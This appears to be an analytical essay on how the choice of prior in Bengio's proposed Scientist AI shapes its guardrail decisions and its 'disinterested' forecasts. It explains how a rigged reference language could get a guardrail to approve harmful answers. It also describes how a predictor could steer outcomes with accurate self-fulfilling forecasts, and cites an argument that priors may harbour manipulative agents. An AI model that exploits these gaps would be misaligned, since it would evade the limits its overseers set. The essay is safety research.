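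*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* goes further and recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that have long gone unsolved. A simple network may recognise cows by the grass behind them, do well on test photographs from the same collection, and fail on a cow at the beach. The paper proposes using a deliberately small network to detect such shortcuts. This advice doesn't contradict the results above, since most problems haven't gone unsolved for long. But it is a reasonable preference against simple hypotheses, and it applies to some of the questions people would most want to ask Scientist AI.

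People also seem to favour short explanations. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) models human learners as holding several hypotheses at once, each with a description in English and an implementation in Python. The prior gives higher probability to hypotheses with shorter English descriptions, while the code determines how well each hypothesis fits the data, since an English sentence doesn't determine its own predictions. Because this is a model of how people think, it can help explain why they might agree on a prior, but not whether they should. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, say that the simplest hypotheses are often the most useful. We can accept this without thinking that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, since a hypothesis can be useful because it is easy to remember or to calculate with.

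### Priors designed to be uninformative

Statisticians have long tried to find priors that add as little information as possible to the data. Bengio's request for a "fairly uninformed flat prior" belongs to this tradition. If one of these priors were clearly right, it would be a direct alternative to a prior based on description length.

A flat prior gives different probabilities depending on which quantity it is flat over. Suppose we know nothing about what share of a new family of solvents is toxic. A prior that is flat over that share gives a 50% chance that less than half of the solvents are toxic. We could equally well choose a prior that is flat over the chance that two solvents picked at random are both toxic, which is the square of the share. That prior gives a 25% chance that less than half are toxic.

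In 1946 the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys found a formula that removes this ambiguity. It gives more weight to regions where a small change in the unknown quantity makes a large difference to the data, and it yields equivalent priors whether we start from the share or its square. But it depends on how the experimenter planned to collect the data. Suppose a laboratory tests ten of the solvents and only the tenth is toxic. The estimated chance that the next one is toxic is then:

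| Prior | Laboratory's plan | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Flat over the share | Either plan | 17% |
| Jeffreys | Test ten solvents | 14% |
| Jeffreys | Stop at the first toxic one | 10% |

The two Jeffreys estimates differ even though the observed data are the same. That could be acceptable for a single experiment, but to use a Jeffreys prior, a system that learns from the whole written record would need a sampling plan describing how people came to write it.

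Reference priors, which the statistician José Bernardo proposed in 1979, maximise how much we can expect to learn from the data about a chosen quantity. With one unknown quantity, they usually agree with Jeffreys's formula. With several, the reference prior can depend on which quantity we want to learn about. This dependence is acceptable in a study with one question, but the Predictor has to answer every question from a single posterior.

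The principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes introduced in 1957, selects the most spread-out distribution consistent with what we already know. If we know only that there are two hypotheses, T and S, it gives each 50%, and the probability that the solvent is toxic comes to 55%. But under S, one website guesses and the other nine copy it, and any of the ten could be the one that guesses. If we list those ten versions separately, T becomes one of eleven hypotheses and gets 1/11, and the probability of toxicity falls to 18%. This is the same difficulty that the essay raises about high-level theories. A guardrail with a 50% threshold would block the solvent under the first list but allow it under the second.

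Maximum entropy can also lead to a prior based on description length. If we fix the average length of a hypothesis, the most spread-out prior declines exponentially with length. The rate of decline depends on the average we chose, and the lengths still depend on the language in which we write the hypotheses.

Jeffreys's formula and reference priors do no better with T and S. Both rely on how the data would differ from one hypothesis to another, and T and S predict the same data, so neither method determines how to divide the probability between them.

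### Charging for computation

Description length ignores how long a program takes to run. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, also penalises slow programs, by roughly one bit each time the running time doubles. Suppose two hypotheses about toxicity fit every solvent tested so far. One derives toxicity by simulating molecules from basic physics, and the other is a rule that checks for a particular group of atoms. The simulation predicts that a new solvent is toxic, while the rule predicts that it is safe.

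| | Simulation | Rule about atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | 100 bits | 120 bits |
| Running time | 2^40 steps (about a trillion) | 2^10 steps (about a thousand) |
| Length plus charge for time | 140 bits | 130 bits |

The description-length prior favours the simulation by about a million to one, which implies that the new solvent is almost certainly toxic. The speed prior favours the rule by about a thousand to one, which implies a 0.1% chance that the solvent is toxic. Both priors are precise, and each expresses a recognisable idea of simplicity.

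A speed prior is much easier for a computer to approximate in practice than Solomonoff's prior. But using it as a guide to the truth requires assuming that nature tends to take little computation. Schmidhuber suggested that whatever process computes the universe might have limited resources, but that is speculation, and simulating quantum physics on an ordinary computer seems to take a great deal of computation. Some of the same simulations would take far fewer steps on a quantum computer, so using a speed prior means choosing a kind of machine as well as a language.

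Scientist AI would behave somewhat as if it had a speed prior even if its designers never chose one, because a network with limited computing power underestimates how well theories fit when they take a lot of computation to use. In the 2025 design, the same network that answers questions may have to estimate the likelihood of the data under each theory. A detailed theory of this kind often gives high probability to only a few outcomes, which take a lot of computation to find. A network that can't find them will assign the probability to other outcomes, and its estimate of the data's likelihood under the theory will be too low.

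Since the error is in the likelihood, it can grow with the data. The speed prior penalized the simulation by 30 bits more than the rule, but it applied that penalty only once. If the network underestimates the simulation's fit by an average of 0.01 bits per record, the simulation loses 100 bits over 10,000 records and 10,000 bits over a million. That would outweigh any plausible difference in description length.

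Bengio and colleagues present this effect as sensible because it lets a system rely on less computationally demanding theories in the domains where they work. That is probably right for predictions. But the size of the effect depends on how much computing power the system has and which domains the designers emphasise in training. In the 2026 paper's terms, the effect is a gap between the Predictor and P_n, which more computation should close. Until it closes, users could not learn from a published P_0 which theories the system actually favours.

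### Can evidence choose between priors?

We can test priors against experience. Each prior gives a probability to the whole record of past observations, and we can compare these probabilities as we would for any two hypotheses. If one prior made the record 2^50 times as probable as another did, we have strong reason to prefer it for similar data. The evidence about neural networks is an informal version of this test, and it counts heavily against treating all possible rules alike.

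Comparing total probabilities doesn't help with hypotheses that make the same predictions, because moving probability from T to S leaves the total unchanged. For those, historians could collect pairs of past theories that fitted the evidence of their day about equally well until later evidence decided between them, and check how often the shorter one won. Under a 2^(-L) prior, a theory three bits shorter than its rival should win about eight times in nine. If such theories won only 60% of the time, the prior would be too steep, or the language used to measure length would be a poor choice.

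In such a test, the historians would have to measure each theory's length in the vocabulary of its time, because theories acquire short names as a result of winning. They would also have few cases, and it takes about a hundred to distinguish a success rate of 89% from one of 80%. Still, the test could reject some languages outright, such as one whose shortest laws all predicted a change on some date that has since passed, because those laws would mostly have failed.

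Checking simplicity's record on past disputes does not solve Goodman's puzzle, because a language in which the simplest laws change next year would have a perfect record so far. A more ordinary version of the puzzle also remains. The disputes in the collection are ones that evidence eventually settled, mostly in the natural sciences. To apply the resulting prior to people's motives, or to claims no one can check, we would have to assume that simplicity is as good a guide there.

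## Do moral or practical values enter the choice of a prior?

In his 1977 essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists choose between theories by applying values. He named five: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, which is a theory's capacity to lead to new findings. Kuhn thought nearly all scientists care about all five but can disagree about what each one means in a particular case and which matters more when two conflict. For example, Copernicus's astronomy gave a simpler rough explanation of why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, because it needed one circle per planet where Ptolemy's needed two, but it was no simpler for calculating where a planet would be next month.

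A description-length prior measures simplicity in bits and fixes how it trades off against accuracy. If one hypothesis is a bit longer than another, it has to make the data twice as probable to reach the same posterior probability. The formula makes this trade-off explicit but doesn't show that it is the right one, and it has no separate term for scope or fruitfulness.

If the word "values" covers simplicity, then, values obviously enter. The worry about Scientist AI is about moral and practical ones.

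### Four claims that sound alike

Elliott and Korf, in *Values in Science*, observe that the concept of values has stayed ambiguous even as the philosophical literature about it has flourished. Someone who calls a prior value-laden could mean any of four things:

- The prior expresses an epistemic value. A committee favours short hypotheses because it takes simplicity to be a mark of a good theory.
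- Someone chose the prior for a moral reason. The committee gives extra weight to hypotheses on which solvents are toxic, because it would rather have a false alarm than a poisoning.
- Choosing the prior has moral consequences. The committee's prior leads a guardrail to release an answer that another prior would have blocked, and someone dies.
- No one can justify the prior without a moral premise. Every argument for the committee's language, followed far enough, relies on a view about what would be good or bad for people.

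Kuhn's argument supports only the claim about epistemic values. Almost any scientific result has moral consequences, even if moral values played no part in reaching it. A slight difference in the measured strength of a steel can determine whether a bridge collapses, but engineers don't base the measurement on their politics. The harder questions are whether a moral aim explains the choice of prior and whether the choice could be justified without one.

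Designers can have both epistemic and practical reasons for choosing a prior. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues supported the description-length prior with Occam's razor, and added that it should also make the system safer. A theory that included a hidden agenda would need extra text, and just ten extra bits would make it about a thousand times less probable. One way to tell whether safety was a reason for the choice or a welcome side effect is to ask what the designers would do if they learned that hidden agendas made theories shorter. Safety was part of their reason if they would then look for another prior, but not if they would keep this one and deal with the danger elsewhere.

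### Rudner's drug and Jeffrey's vaccine

Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can keep moral values out of their conclusions. Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that the usual defence had been to separate how scientists discover ideas from how they justify them. Personal and cultural influences might affect discovery, but only reason and evidence counted in justification.

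In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that value judgments are part of the scientific method itself. He didn't rely on the fact that scientists are human or that people have to decide which problems are worth studying, because a defender of value-free science can reply that these things happen outside the method. He argued instead that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that its probability is high enough, and how high is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of something toxic than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

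Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk. The arithmetic is the same as for the gardener deciding whether to cover the plants. If wrongly declaring the drug safe is 999 times as bad as wrongly declaring it dangerous, a scientist should declare it safe only when the probability that it is safe exceeds 99.9%. If the ratio for the buckles is 9 to 1, the probability need only exceed 90%.

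Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that acceptance would require value judgements and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. The hypothesis "this batch is free of live virus" doesn't specify who will receive the injections. If its probability were 99%, say, a vet might reasonably inject a monkey while a doctor reasonably refused to inject a child. A scientist who simply passed or failed the batch would therefore give one of them bad advice. The problem is worse for scientific laws, because people rely on the same law in countless decisions with different stakes. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist give everyone the same probability, and that the doctor and the vet apply their own standards to it.

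He acknowledged three drawbacks. The proposal needs a satisfactory theory of how probable a hypothesis is on given evidence, it would be very hard to carry out in practice, and it looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a probability beside them. Scientist AI is in effect an attempt to remove the practical difficulty by building a machine that can attach a probability to any claim someone asks about. There is still no satisfactory theory of how probable given evidence makes a hypothesis, and much of what such a theory would have to supply is a prior.

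### Is fixing a probability also a decision?

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that determining that a hypothesis has probability p means accepting another hypothesis, that its probability is p. If accepting hypotheses requires value judgements, then so does determining their probabilities. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses of any kind, including hypotheses about probabilities. He seems right on this point, since a person can be 70% confident of rain, and pack accordingly, without first accepting a hypothesis about their own confidence.

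The rejoinder has more force when the probability itself is uncertain. It never is for an ideal Bayesian, but it often is for people and for a neural network that only approximates P_n. Bengio and colleagues deal with this by adding a safety margin. If the network's estimate of the probability of harm could be off by one percentage point and the limit is 5%, the guardrail should start blocking at 4%. The right margin depends partly on how bad a missed danger would be, so a value judgement enters at the guardrail, where the design has room for it.

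A margin of this kind can't account for disagreement about P_0. The network's answer is an estimate of P_n, so it can be too high or too low, but P_n itself is undefined until someone chooses P_0. Jeffrey recognized this problem in a footnote about the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's theory, in which the probability of a hypothesis on given evidence is a matter of logic, so no one has to accept anything. Jeffrey noted that the difficulty might return at a deeper level, because Carnap's theory allows many functions for computing that probability, and Carnap called the choice among them a practical decision.

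Carnap's functions show how much can depend on such a decision. One family of them, for a question with two possible answers, estimates the chance that the next solvent is toxic as

(number found toxic + λ/2) ÷ (number tested + λ),

where λ sets how much weight to give an initial assumption that toxic and safe are equally likely. For the laboratory that found one toxic solvent in ten, setting λ to 2 gives the same 17% as the flat prior, while 0 gives 10% and 10 gives 30%. Carnap compared choosing such a method to choosing a tool, which its owner can exchange for another if it doesn't work well.

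Carnap had also said that the choice of a language for science is a practical question, to which no theory gives a true or false answer. Rudner took this as an admission that the choice is a question of value, and likened it to deciding whether the next administration should be Democratic or Republican. On this reading, choosing a prior that measures description lengths in a particular language is close to a political choice.

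But "practical" is too broad a term to support that conclusion. Engineers may write hypotheses in Python because they know it well, or cap running times so that the calculation finishes, as Ozelim and Zenil did at 1,024 steps. These choices serve practical aims, not moral or political ones, yet they count as value-laden by the definition used here. Any real system will involve some choices like these, and most would worry nobody. They matter when the convenient option makes some dangers look less likely than another option would.

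Rudner also cited the philosopher W. V. Quine for support, who denied any sharp line between choosing a language and choosing a theory. But Quine's view can also be used against Rudner. If choosing a vocabulary is partly a guess about which categories matter in nature, evidence can count for or against the vocabulary, as it does for any other hypothesis.

### Hedging, methods and models

The philosopher Gregor Betz later defended value-free science in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), arguing that scientists can hedge their claims until no reasonable person would doubt them. For example, they can replace a disputable estimate of 2% risk with a range of 0.5% to 4%, which may be beyond reasonable doubt. Whoever acts on the range then has to make the value judgement, as Jeffrey wanted. But Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientific advisers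 have to make value judgements for deep-seated pragmatic reasons, including the form in which they must communicate their results. A guardrail is an extreme case because it needs results in a particular form. If its limit is 1%, it can't use a range of 0.5% to 4% until someone decides which end to act on.

Douglas extended the argument from inductive risk to choices of method made long before there is any conclusion to report. As Parker and Winsberg (2017) summarise her view in *Values and evidence*, moral values may properly influence such a choice when no one knows which option would give the most accurate results, the options tend to err in different directions, and some of those errors would be particularly bad. Suppose a researcher studying whether a chemical causes cancer can't tell if certain tumours are malignant. Counting them all as malignant makes it less likely that a dangerous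 chemical will pass as safe.

A Bayesian has a good reply to this example, which is that someone who knows the cautious rule can correct for it, so the caution need not affect their conclusion. If 30 tumours are clearly malignant and 20 are ambiguous, the rule counts all 50 as malignant. But someone who knows the rule, and knows that about 30% of ambiguous tumours turn out to be malignant, will expect the true figure to be about 36.

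The reply assumes that someone knows the 30%. The philosopher Daniel Steel objected in 2015 that scientists often lack precise degrees of belief to put into Bayes' rule, as Parker and Winsberg report. They have to decide how to represent their uncertainty, often by picking a standard shape such as a flat distribution or a bell curve, and that decision carries inductive risk like any other. For example, a bell curve gives about a 0.1% chance that a patient's sensitivity to a drug is more than three standard deviations above average. A flat distribution with the same average and standard deviation gives no chance, because it ends 1.7 standard deviations above average. A researcher who worries about unusually sensitive patients has a reason to prefer the bell curve even before knowing which shape is more accurate.

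Steel's objection applies to the prior, P_0, more directly than Douglas's does. A Bayesian can correct for a cautious way of counting tumours by conditioning on it, but conditioning has to start from some prior. Parker and Winsberg point out that defenders of the Bayesian view claimed only that values needn't affect how far new evidence should move a probability, not that the probability is independent of values in every respect. Their claim could be true of Scientist AI even if values affected the choice of its prior.

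Parker and Winsberg's own argument is about scientific models. Scientists who want the probability of a hypothesis given everything they know usually can't compute it, so they let a simplified model stand in for some of their knowledge. People build models for a purpose. A national weather service cares more about rain and surface temperature at home than about wind speeds high over Antarctica, so it tolerates simplifications that make the Antarctic winds inaccurate. Later parts of the model may then compensate for earlier simplifications, so the old priorities can keep affecting its results after the service's priorities have changed. If the service had had different interests, it would have built a different model and got different probabilities from the same background knowledge. It often can't correct for this because no one knows exactly how the errors interact. This influence differs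 from wishful thinking, because caring about rain makes a rain forecast more accurate without biasing it toward more or less rain.

English resembles such a model when it serves as the reference language for a prior, because its short words reflect what mattered to earlier speakers. Their values helped shape the prior, but nobody chose the word "poison" to bias a guardrail, and nobody chose the prior because of those values.

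Parker (2014), in *Values and uncertainties in climate prediction, revisited*, criticised Winsberg's earlier argument that social values unavoidably influence the probabilities that climate models produce. Parker's objections didn't wholly undermine that conclusion, but they suggested that Winsberg had exaggerated the influence. The influence of values through priors may also be easy to exaggerate, especially on questions where there is so much data that the prior has little effect on the result.

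### What "neutral" might mean

In *Beyond Subjective and Objective in Statistics* (2017), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Christian Hennig suggested replacing "objective" with transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality, and "subjective" with awareness of multiple perspectives and of context. They added stability, which is roughly whether the conclusions hold under reasonable changes to the assumptions. A prior can have several of these qualities and lack the rest.

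Their vocabulary helps in assessing the "epistemically neutral" prior that Bengio and colleagues request. A published language with published rules for counting bits would be fully transparent, and it could be impartial in the sense that no one designed it to favour a company or a cause. We can check its correspondence to reality wherever the data eventually settle a question. But the choice between T (ten websites report the facts about a solvent) and S (one site guesses and nine copy it) is unstable because a difference of a few bits reverses the conclusion, and there may be no consensus about which language is better. It would be misleading to call the prior "objective" because it is transparent, which would hide these problems, or "subjective" because it is unstable, which would suggest that people chose it by feeling alone.

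### Where Scientist AI puts its values

Scientist AI follows Jeffrey's strategy closely. The Predictor supplies probabilities, which is the scientist's role in Jeffrey's account. The people who set up the guardrail make the moral decisions, and they have to make at least three.

The first is the harmful event, H, which the designers describe in ordinary language. Bengio and colleagues give examples in which H is a meaningful reduction, caused by the system, in people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, or severe mental-health harm to some number of a chatbot's initially healthy users. They don't try to settle which events should count as harmful, and they argue that H doesn't have to be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. That is slightly too strong, since H also determines which queries must get a minimum weight in training.

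Designers must also choose a limit for single answers, α. The guardrail compares two forecasts from the Predictor:

increase in risk = log-odds of H if the system answers − log-odds of H if it abstains,

counting a decrease as zero. The system withholds the answer if the increase reaches α. A separate limit, A_safe, applies to the whole deployed system, because many acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable risk. If the increases simply add, ten answers that each raise the log-odds by 0.2 multiply the odds of harm by about seven, though every one of them would pass a limit of 0.25.

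Using abstention as the baseline is a less visible value judgement. The formula assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which isn't true when a doctor urgently needs to know the dose of an antidote. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

The prior and the dataset are supposed to be "purely epistemic inputs". The boundary between them and the value judgments is a little blurred even in the design, because the Predictor has to interpret H. Suppose the designers wrote "serious harm to a person", and a certain answer carries a 5% chance of causing at least a bad headache and a 0.1% chance of causing lasting injury. If the Predictor gives a 10% probability to the reading that counts a bad headache as serious harm, its estimate of harm is about 0.6%. If it gives that reading 30%, the estimate is about 1.6%. Evidence about how people use "serious" will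 narrow this down, but whatever it leaves open depends on the prior. The designers can easily fix this case by adding a sentence about headaches, but they won't think of every ambiguity.

### One question, two languages

A clearer test is a case in which everyone agrees what harm means. Suppose a user asks a question about the solvent, and someone could misuse the answer. Answering would lead to serious harm with probability 4% if T is true and 0.2% if S is true. If S is true, the solvent probably isn't toxic, and a would-be poisoner who relied on those websites would probably get other details wrong too. If the system abstains, the probability of harm is 0.1% either way. The designers have decided to block any answer that brings the probability of harm to 1% or more.

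As before, T is three bits shorter than S in language A and three bits longer in language B, and the data don't distinguish between the two hypotheses.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability of T | 8/9 | 1/9 |
| Probability of harm if the system answers | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Answering multiplies the odds of harm by | 37 | 6 |
| Guardrail with a 1% limit | Blocks | Answers |

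In language A the estimate is 8/9 × 4% + 1/9 × 0.2%, and in language B the weights are swapped. Using the official formula makes no difference here. A limit of a tenfold increase in the odds (an α of about 2.3) also falls between 6 and 37.

The two systems have the same H, limit, data and perfectly trained network. They differ only in one input, which was supposed to contain no values. If T and S were equally long, the estimate would be 2.1% and the guardrail would block the answer. The guardrail allows the answer only if S is at least 1.9 bits shorter than T, and a change of wording can make a bigger difference than that.

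People who disliked language B's verdict on this question could change it by lowering the limit to 0.5%. But suppose the estimates for a second question are reversed, at 0.6% in A and 3.6% in B. A 1% limit in language A blocks the first answer and releases the second. No limit in language B does the same, because any limit strict enough to block the first answer also blocks the second. The limit sets how cautious the system is in general, while the prior affects which dangers it gives more weight.

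Someone who could see only the guardrail's decisions would also find it hard to tell the designer's beliefs about probability from their values. A designer who thinks T is eight times as probable as S will block and release the same answers as one who thinks they are equally probable but gives everything at stake under T eight times the weight. The statistician Herman Rubin made the general point in 1987 that a rational person's choices aren't enough to separate their prior from their values. In Scientist AI we could separate them, provided that the designers publish the prior and the limits, and that nobody has adjusted the prior to reflect values or the limits to reflect beliefs about probability.

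### Does knowing the consequences make the choice value-laden?

A designer who has seen the table still has to pick a language, and nothing in the evidence favours A over B for this kind of question.

People who call the choice value-laden can point out that all of Douglas's conditions hold. The designer doesn't know which language is more accurate, the two err in different directions, and one of the errors could lead to someone being poisoned. We usually hold people responsible for foreseeable harm even if their minds were on something else, and it's hard to see why choosing a prior should be an exception. Tossing a coin doesn't remove that responsibility. Magnus (2018), in *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence*, discusses the objection that a random or arbitrary decision could fill the role that values are supposed to play in science, and argues that it doesn't hold in general.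 In this case a coin would pick a language without any moral premise, but a designer who let it decide whether a guardrail notices a possible poisoning would have to justify doing so, and couldn't without mentioning what was at stake.

The opposing case rests on the difference between foreseeing an effect and choosing something because of it. Someone who calibrates thermometers for a hospital knows that a higher reading will send more patients to intensive care, but should ignore this while calibrating. This is because, as Jeffrey argued about the vaccine, many people use the same number, and a tilt that protects one of them can hurt another. Suppose the designer picks language A because it leads to higher estimates of the solvent's toxicity. A hospital considering the solvent as a disinfectant then gets an exaggerated estimate from the same Predictor and rejects the solvent, and patients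 die of infections it would have prevented. No tilt is cautious for every decision, so caution belongs in the limits, which each user can set separately.

Jeffrey made a related criticism of the statistician Abraham Wald's rule that experimenters should minimise the worst loss they could suffer. Wald had shown that, under weak conditions, following the rule amounts to adopting the prior least favourable to the experimenter. Experimenters fear different things, so each would in effect assume that this is the worst possible world for them. A manufacturer who fears a needless ban on its solvent and a parent who fears a poisoning would adopt opposite priors about the same chemical. Jeffrey objected that this credits nature with far too much interest in human likes and dislikes. He conceded that extreme caution is a wise way to act in some situations, but denied that it gives a general account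 of what is probable.

The second case is the stronger argument about how to choose a prior. It gives designers a good reason not to let their fears influence P_0, and the hospital example shows that this reason is partly moral, because an untilted number serves more people better. A moral reason for keeping moral aims out of the prior doesn't put them back in, just as a judge's moral reasons for impartiality don't make the verdict partial. We can check whether a designer has followed this advice in the same way we check for hidden agendas. If the designer would still pick the same language with the harms reversed, to 4% under S and 0.2% under T, then the harms didn't determine the choice.

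But passing that test doesn't give a reason for the designer's choice of language. If evidence and simplicity provide no further grounds for choosing between A and B, the choice is arbitrary, but that doesn't make it a moral one. The example therefore doesn't show that no one can justify a prior without a moral premise. The decision to deploy a guardrail does need a moral justification when an arbitrary choice determines whether it blocks a dangerous answer. The people who set H and the limits can't make that decision responsibly unless they know which of the guardrail's verdicts would change in another reasonable language.

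## Can a prior be neutral about the consequences of the predictions it leads to?

Some forecasts affect whether they come true. If a widely trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money, and the bank may fail because of the prediction. A system with a goal could exploit this by choosing whichever self-fulfilling forecast served that goal. Bengio and colleagues want a "disinterested" Predictor, meaning one with no stake in what its answers bring about. Their 2026 paper defines this idea formally, and the definition depends on the prior.

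### Swapping one future for another

The definition starts by dividing everything the system reasons about into past and future. The past contains the training data, anything that could have caused those data, and the causal models themselves. The future contains the answers the system releases and whatever those answers might affect. A permitted reshuffle, σ, replaces each possible world with another that has the same past, and each event with one that has the same prior probability. A predictor is consequence-invariant if no permitted reshuffle changes its answers:

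Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx),

where σy is the statement that takes the place of y.

Suppose a fair coin toss next month will decide whether a new hospital is built on the east or west side of a city. Swapping heads with tails and east with west leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, so a consequence-invariant predictor must give each side 50%. If the past already settles that the hospital will be built on the east side, no swap that preserves the past and the prior probabilities can change the location, so the definition doesn't constrain the prediction.

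Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior always has this property. By the definition of conditional probability,

P_n(σy | σx) = P_0(σy, σx, D_n) ÷ P_0(σx, D_n).

The dataset D_n belongs to the past, so the reshuffle does not change it. The numerator is therefore the prior probability of the reshuffled version of "y, x and D_n". Since reshuffles preserve prior probabilities, it equals P_0(y, x, D_n). The denominator equals P_0(x, D_n) for the same reason, and dividing the numerator by the denominator gives P_n(y | x).

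Consequence-invariance doesn't imply accuracy, since a predictor that answered 50% to every question would have it. A half-trained network almost certainly won't have it, because its errors will be lopsided. Bengio and colleagues therefore apply the requirement to the training objective rather than to the network. The objective must give a network and its reshuffled counterpart the same score. An objective that rewarded networks for getting the hospital built in the east would violate this, because swapping east and west would change the scores.

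### A walk with self-fulfilling forecasts

In the paper's main example, a marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right each turn. Before each step, the system announces a probability that the marker will go right. If the announced probability is between 25% and 75%, say 60%, it becomes the actual probability.

A system could steer the marker here even if all its forecasts were accurate. It could announce 75% whenever the marker is below +10 and 25% whenever it is above. Every forecast would be correct, and the marker would reach +10 in about 20 turns.

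Reflecting the line around 0 turns "75% to the right at +5" into "25% to the right at −5". If the prior treats all possible announcements as equally likely, the reflection leaves it unchanged. Consequence-invariance then requires the chances of a step to the right at any position and at its mirror image to add up to 100%.

| System | Announces at −5 | Announces at +5 | Sum | Passes the mirror test |
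|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always announces 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | Yes |
| Steers towards +10 | 75% | 75% | 150% | No |
| Steers towards 0 | 75% | 25% | 100% | Yes |

The last row shows a gap that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Zero is its own mirror image, so a system can steer towards it and still meet the definition. The gap closes if the marker moves around a ring from a random starting point, because no position on the ring is special and a consequence-invariant system can't steer towards any particular one. How much the definition protects in a realistic case depends on how many such symmetries the world has, a question they leave for later work.

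### "Only up to the evenness of the prior"

The mirror test works only because the prior treats all announcements alike. Suppose the prior instead gives a 90% chance that the system will announce as if it were aiming for +10, and a 10% chance that it will announce as if it were aiming for −10. Reflection would swap these two probabilities, so it would not preserve the prior, and the mirror test would not apply. When the marker is at 0, the posterior gives a 70% chance of a step to the right (0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25%). If the system announces this figure, the marker drifts to the right. The posterior is still consequence-invariant, because the proof works for every prior.

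Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of invariance provides neutrality "only up to the evenness of the prior". In one case they consider, the prior is certain of one particular set of self-fulfilling announcements, so the posterior repeats those announcements and still satisfies the definition. They conclude that any definition of invariance that P_n satisfies must be sensitive to the prior.

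Consequence-invariance has no effect on the dispute about the solvent. T (ten websites report the facts) and S (one site guesses and nine copy it) are causal models, which count as part of the past, so no permitted reshuffle exchanges them. The posteriors in languages A and B are both consequence-invariant, although the chance of harm from answering is six times as high under one as under the other.

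The paper describes updating as "consequence-blind" because a hypothesis gains or loses probability according to how well it explains the data, regardless of what would happen if someone deployed the result. This accurately describes the step from the prior, P_0, to the posterior, P_n. For P_0 itself, Bengio and colleagues state only an intention that it be neutral, and the proof doesn't show that it is.

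### How much the safety case needs from the prior

The main safety theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues argue that this probability is tiny, because serious harm would require many errors in the same direction. In one illustration, it requires a guardrail to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users of a mental-health chatbot. If 1% of networks made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, a fraction of 10^(-20,000) of networks would make all 10,000. Consequence-invariant training is supposed to ensure that nothing makes training more likely to produce one of those networks.

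In this argument, an error means a departure from P_n. If an uneven prior makes P_n itself too low for all 10,000 replies, a perfectly trained network will approve them all without error, and the theorem gives no protection against this.

The test for whether a Predictor is dangerous has the same weakness, because it uses P_n to measure the harm. Answering the question about the solvent multiplies the odds of harm by 6 under B's posterior and by 37 under A's. Suppose that answer is the system's only output and the designers accept up to a tenfold increase in the odds. The test then classifies a guardrail built in B as safe if it uses B's posterior to measure the harm, but as dangerous if it uses A's.

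Bengio and colleagues add a separate assumption that a system guided by P_n stays within the limit for the whole deployment. They write that whether P_n recognises the relevant hazards is "not settled by our theorems". So the safety case assumes a neutral prior and depends a good deal on that assumption.

The paper's exclusion of priors engineered to cause harm is reasonable for a theorem about training, but engineering one wouldn't be hard. Almost any prior corresponds to some code, so a solvent manufacturer could sponsor a reference language in which S is short and publish exact rules for counting its bits. A careless team could also adopt that language out of habit. In both cases, the system would have the same P_0 and release the same answers. The exclusion depends on how someone arrived at the prior, which can't be determined from the mathematics.

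Designers could also select a prior by its consequences without intending to rig it. The paper's rule against consequence-dependent training signals applies to the objective, the update rule and the choice between saved versions of the network. Suppose a company trains a Predictor in each of ten languages, deploys all ten, and keeps the language whose Predictor earned the most money. Every training run complies with the rule, but the company has chosen its prior based on the consequences of the predictions. Only the assumption of a neutral prior excludes this.

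### Is an uneven prior a goal?

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues defined a goal-directed agent as one that "breaks an a priori symmetry" by preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. In their view, a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) has no preference if it is trained with the ordinary log score, but it does if its designers artificially give one category double weight.

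The weighting in this example is hard to distinguish from an ordinary prior. Suppose that 10% of a group of solvents are toxic, and the designers count each toxic one twice in the log score. The best report is then 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9), or 18%. A system that keeps the ordinary log score but doubles the prior odds of toxicity, from 1:9 to 2:9, also reports 18%. Yet by the 2025 account, the first system reflects a preference, while the second might only reflect a different opinion.

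*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because any measure shows only how well some formal model fits the system. In the 2025 definition, the prior is part of that model and determines which outcomes start out symmetrical, so a system that looks neutral relative to one prior can look biased relative to another.

Still, an uneven prior probably doesn't give the Predictor a goal. A forecaster who expects more rain than sunshine doesn't necessarily want rain. An agent that wants the marker at +10 will look for another route if someone blocks the first one, whereas an uneven prior only raises some probabilities and lowers others. The person who made the prior uneven may well have a goal, and the Predictor can serve that goal without having any of its own.

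### Simple universes with agents in them

Bengio and colleagues expect that under a broad prior, mechanisms able to sustain a difficult and harmful plan will make up a small part of the space of models, because most mechanisms lack the necessary coordination. That is plausible if every model counts equally, but a description-length prior gives more weight to models with shorter descriptions, and a very short program can produce highly coordinated behaviour. In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff's prior might for this reason give a lot of weight to programs containing agents who try to manipulate whoever uses the prior.

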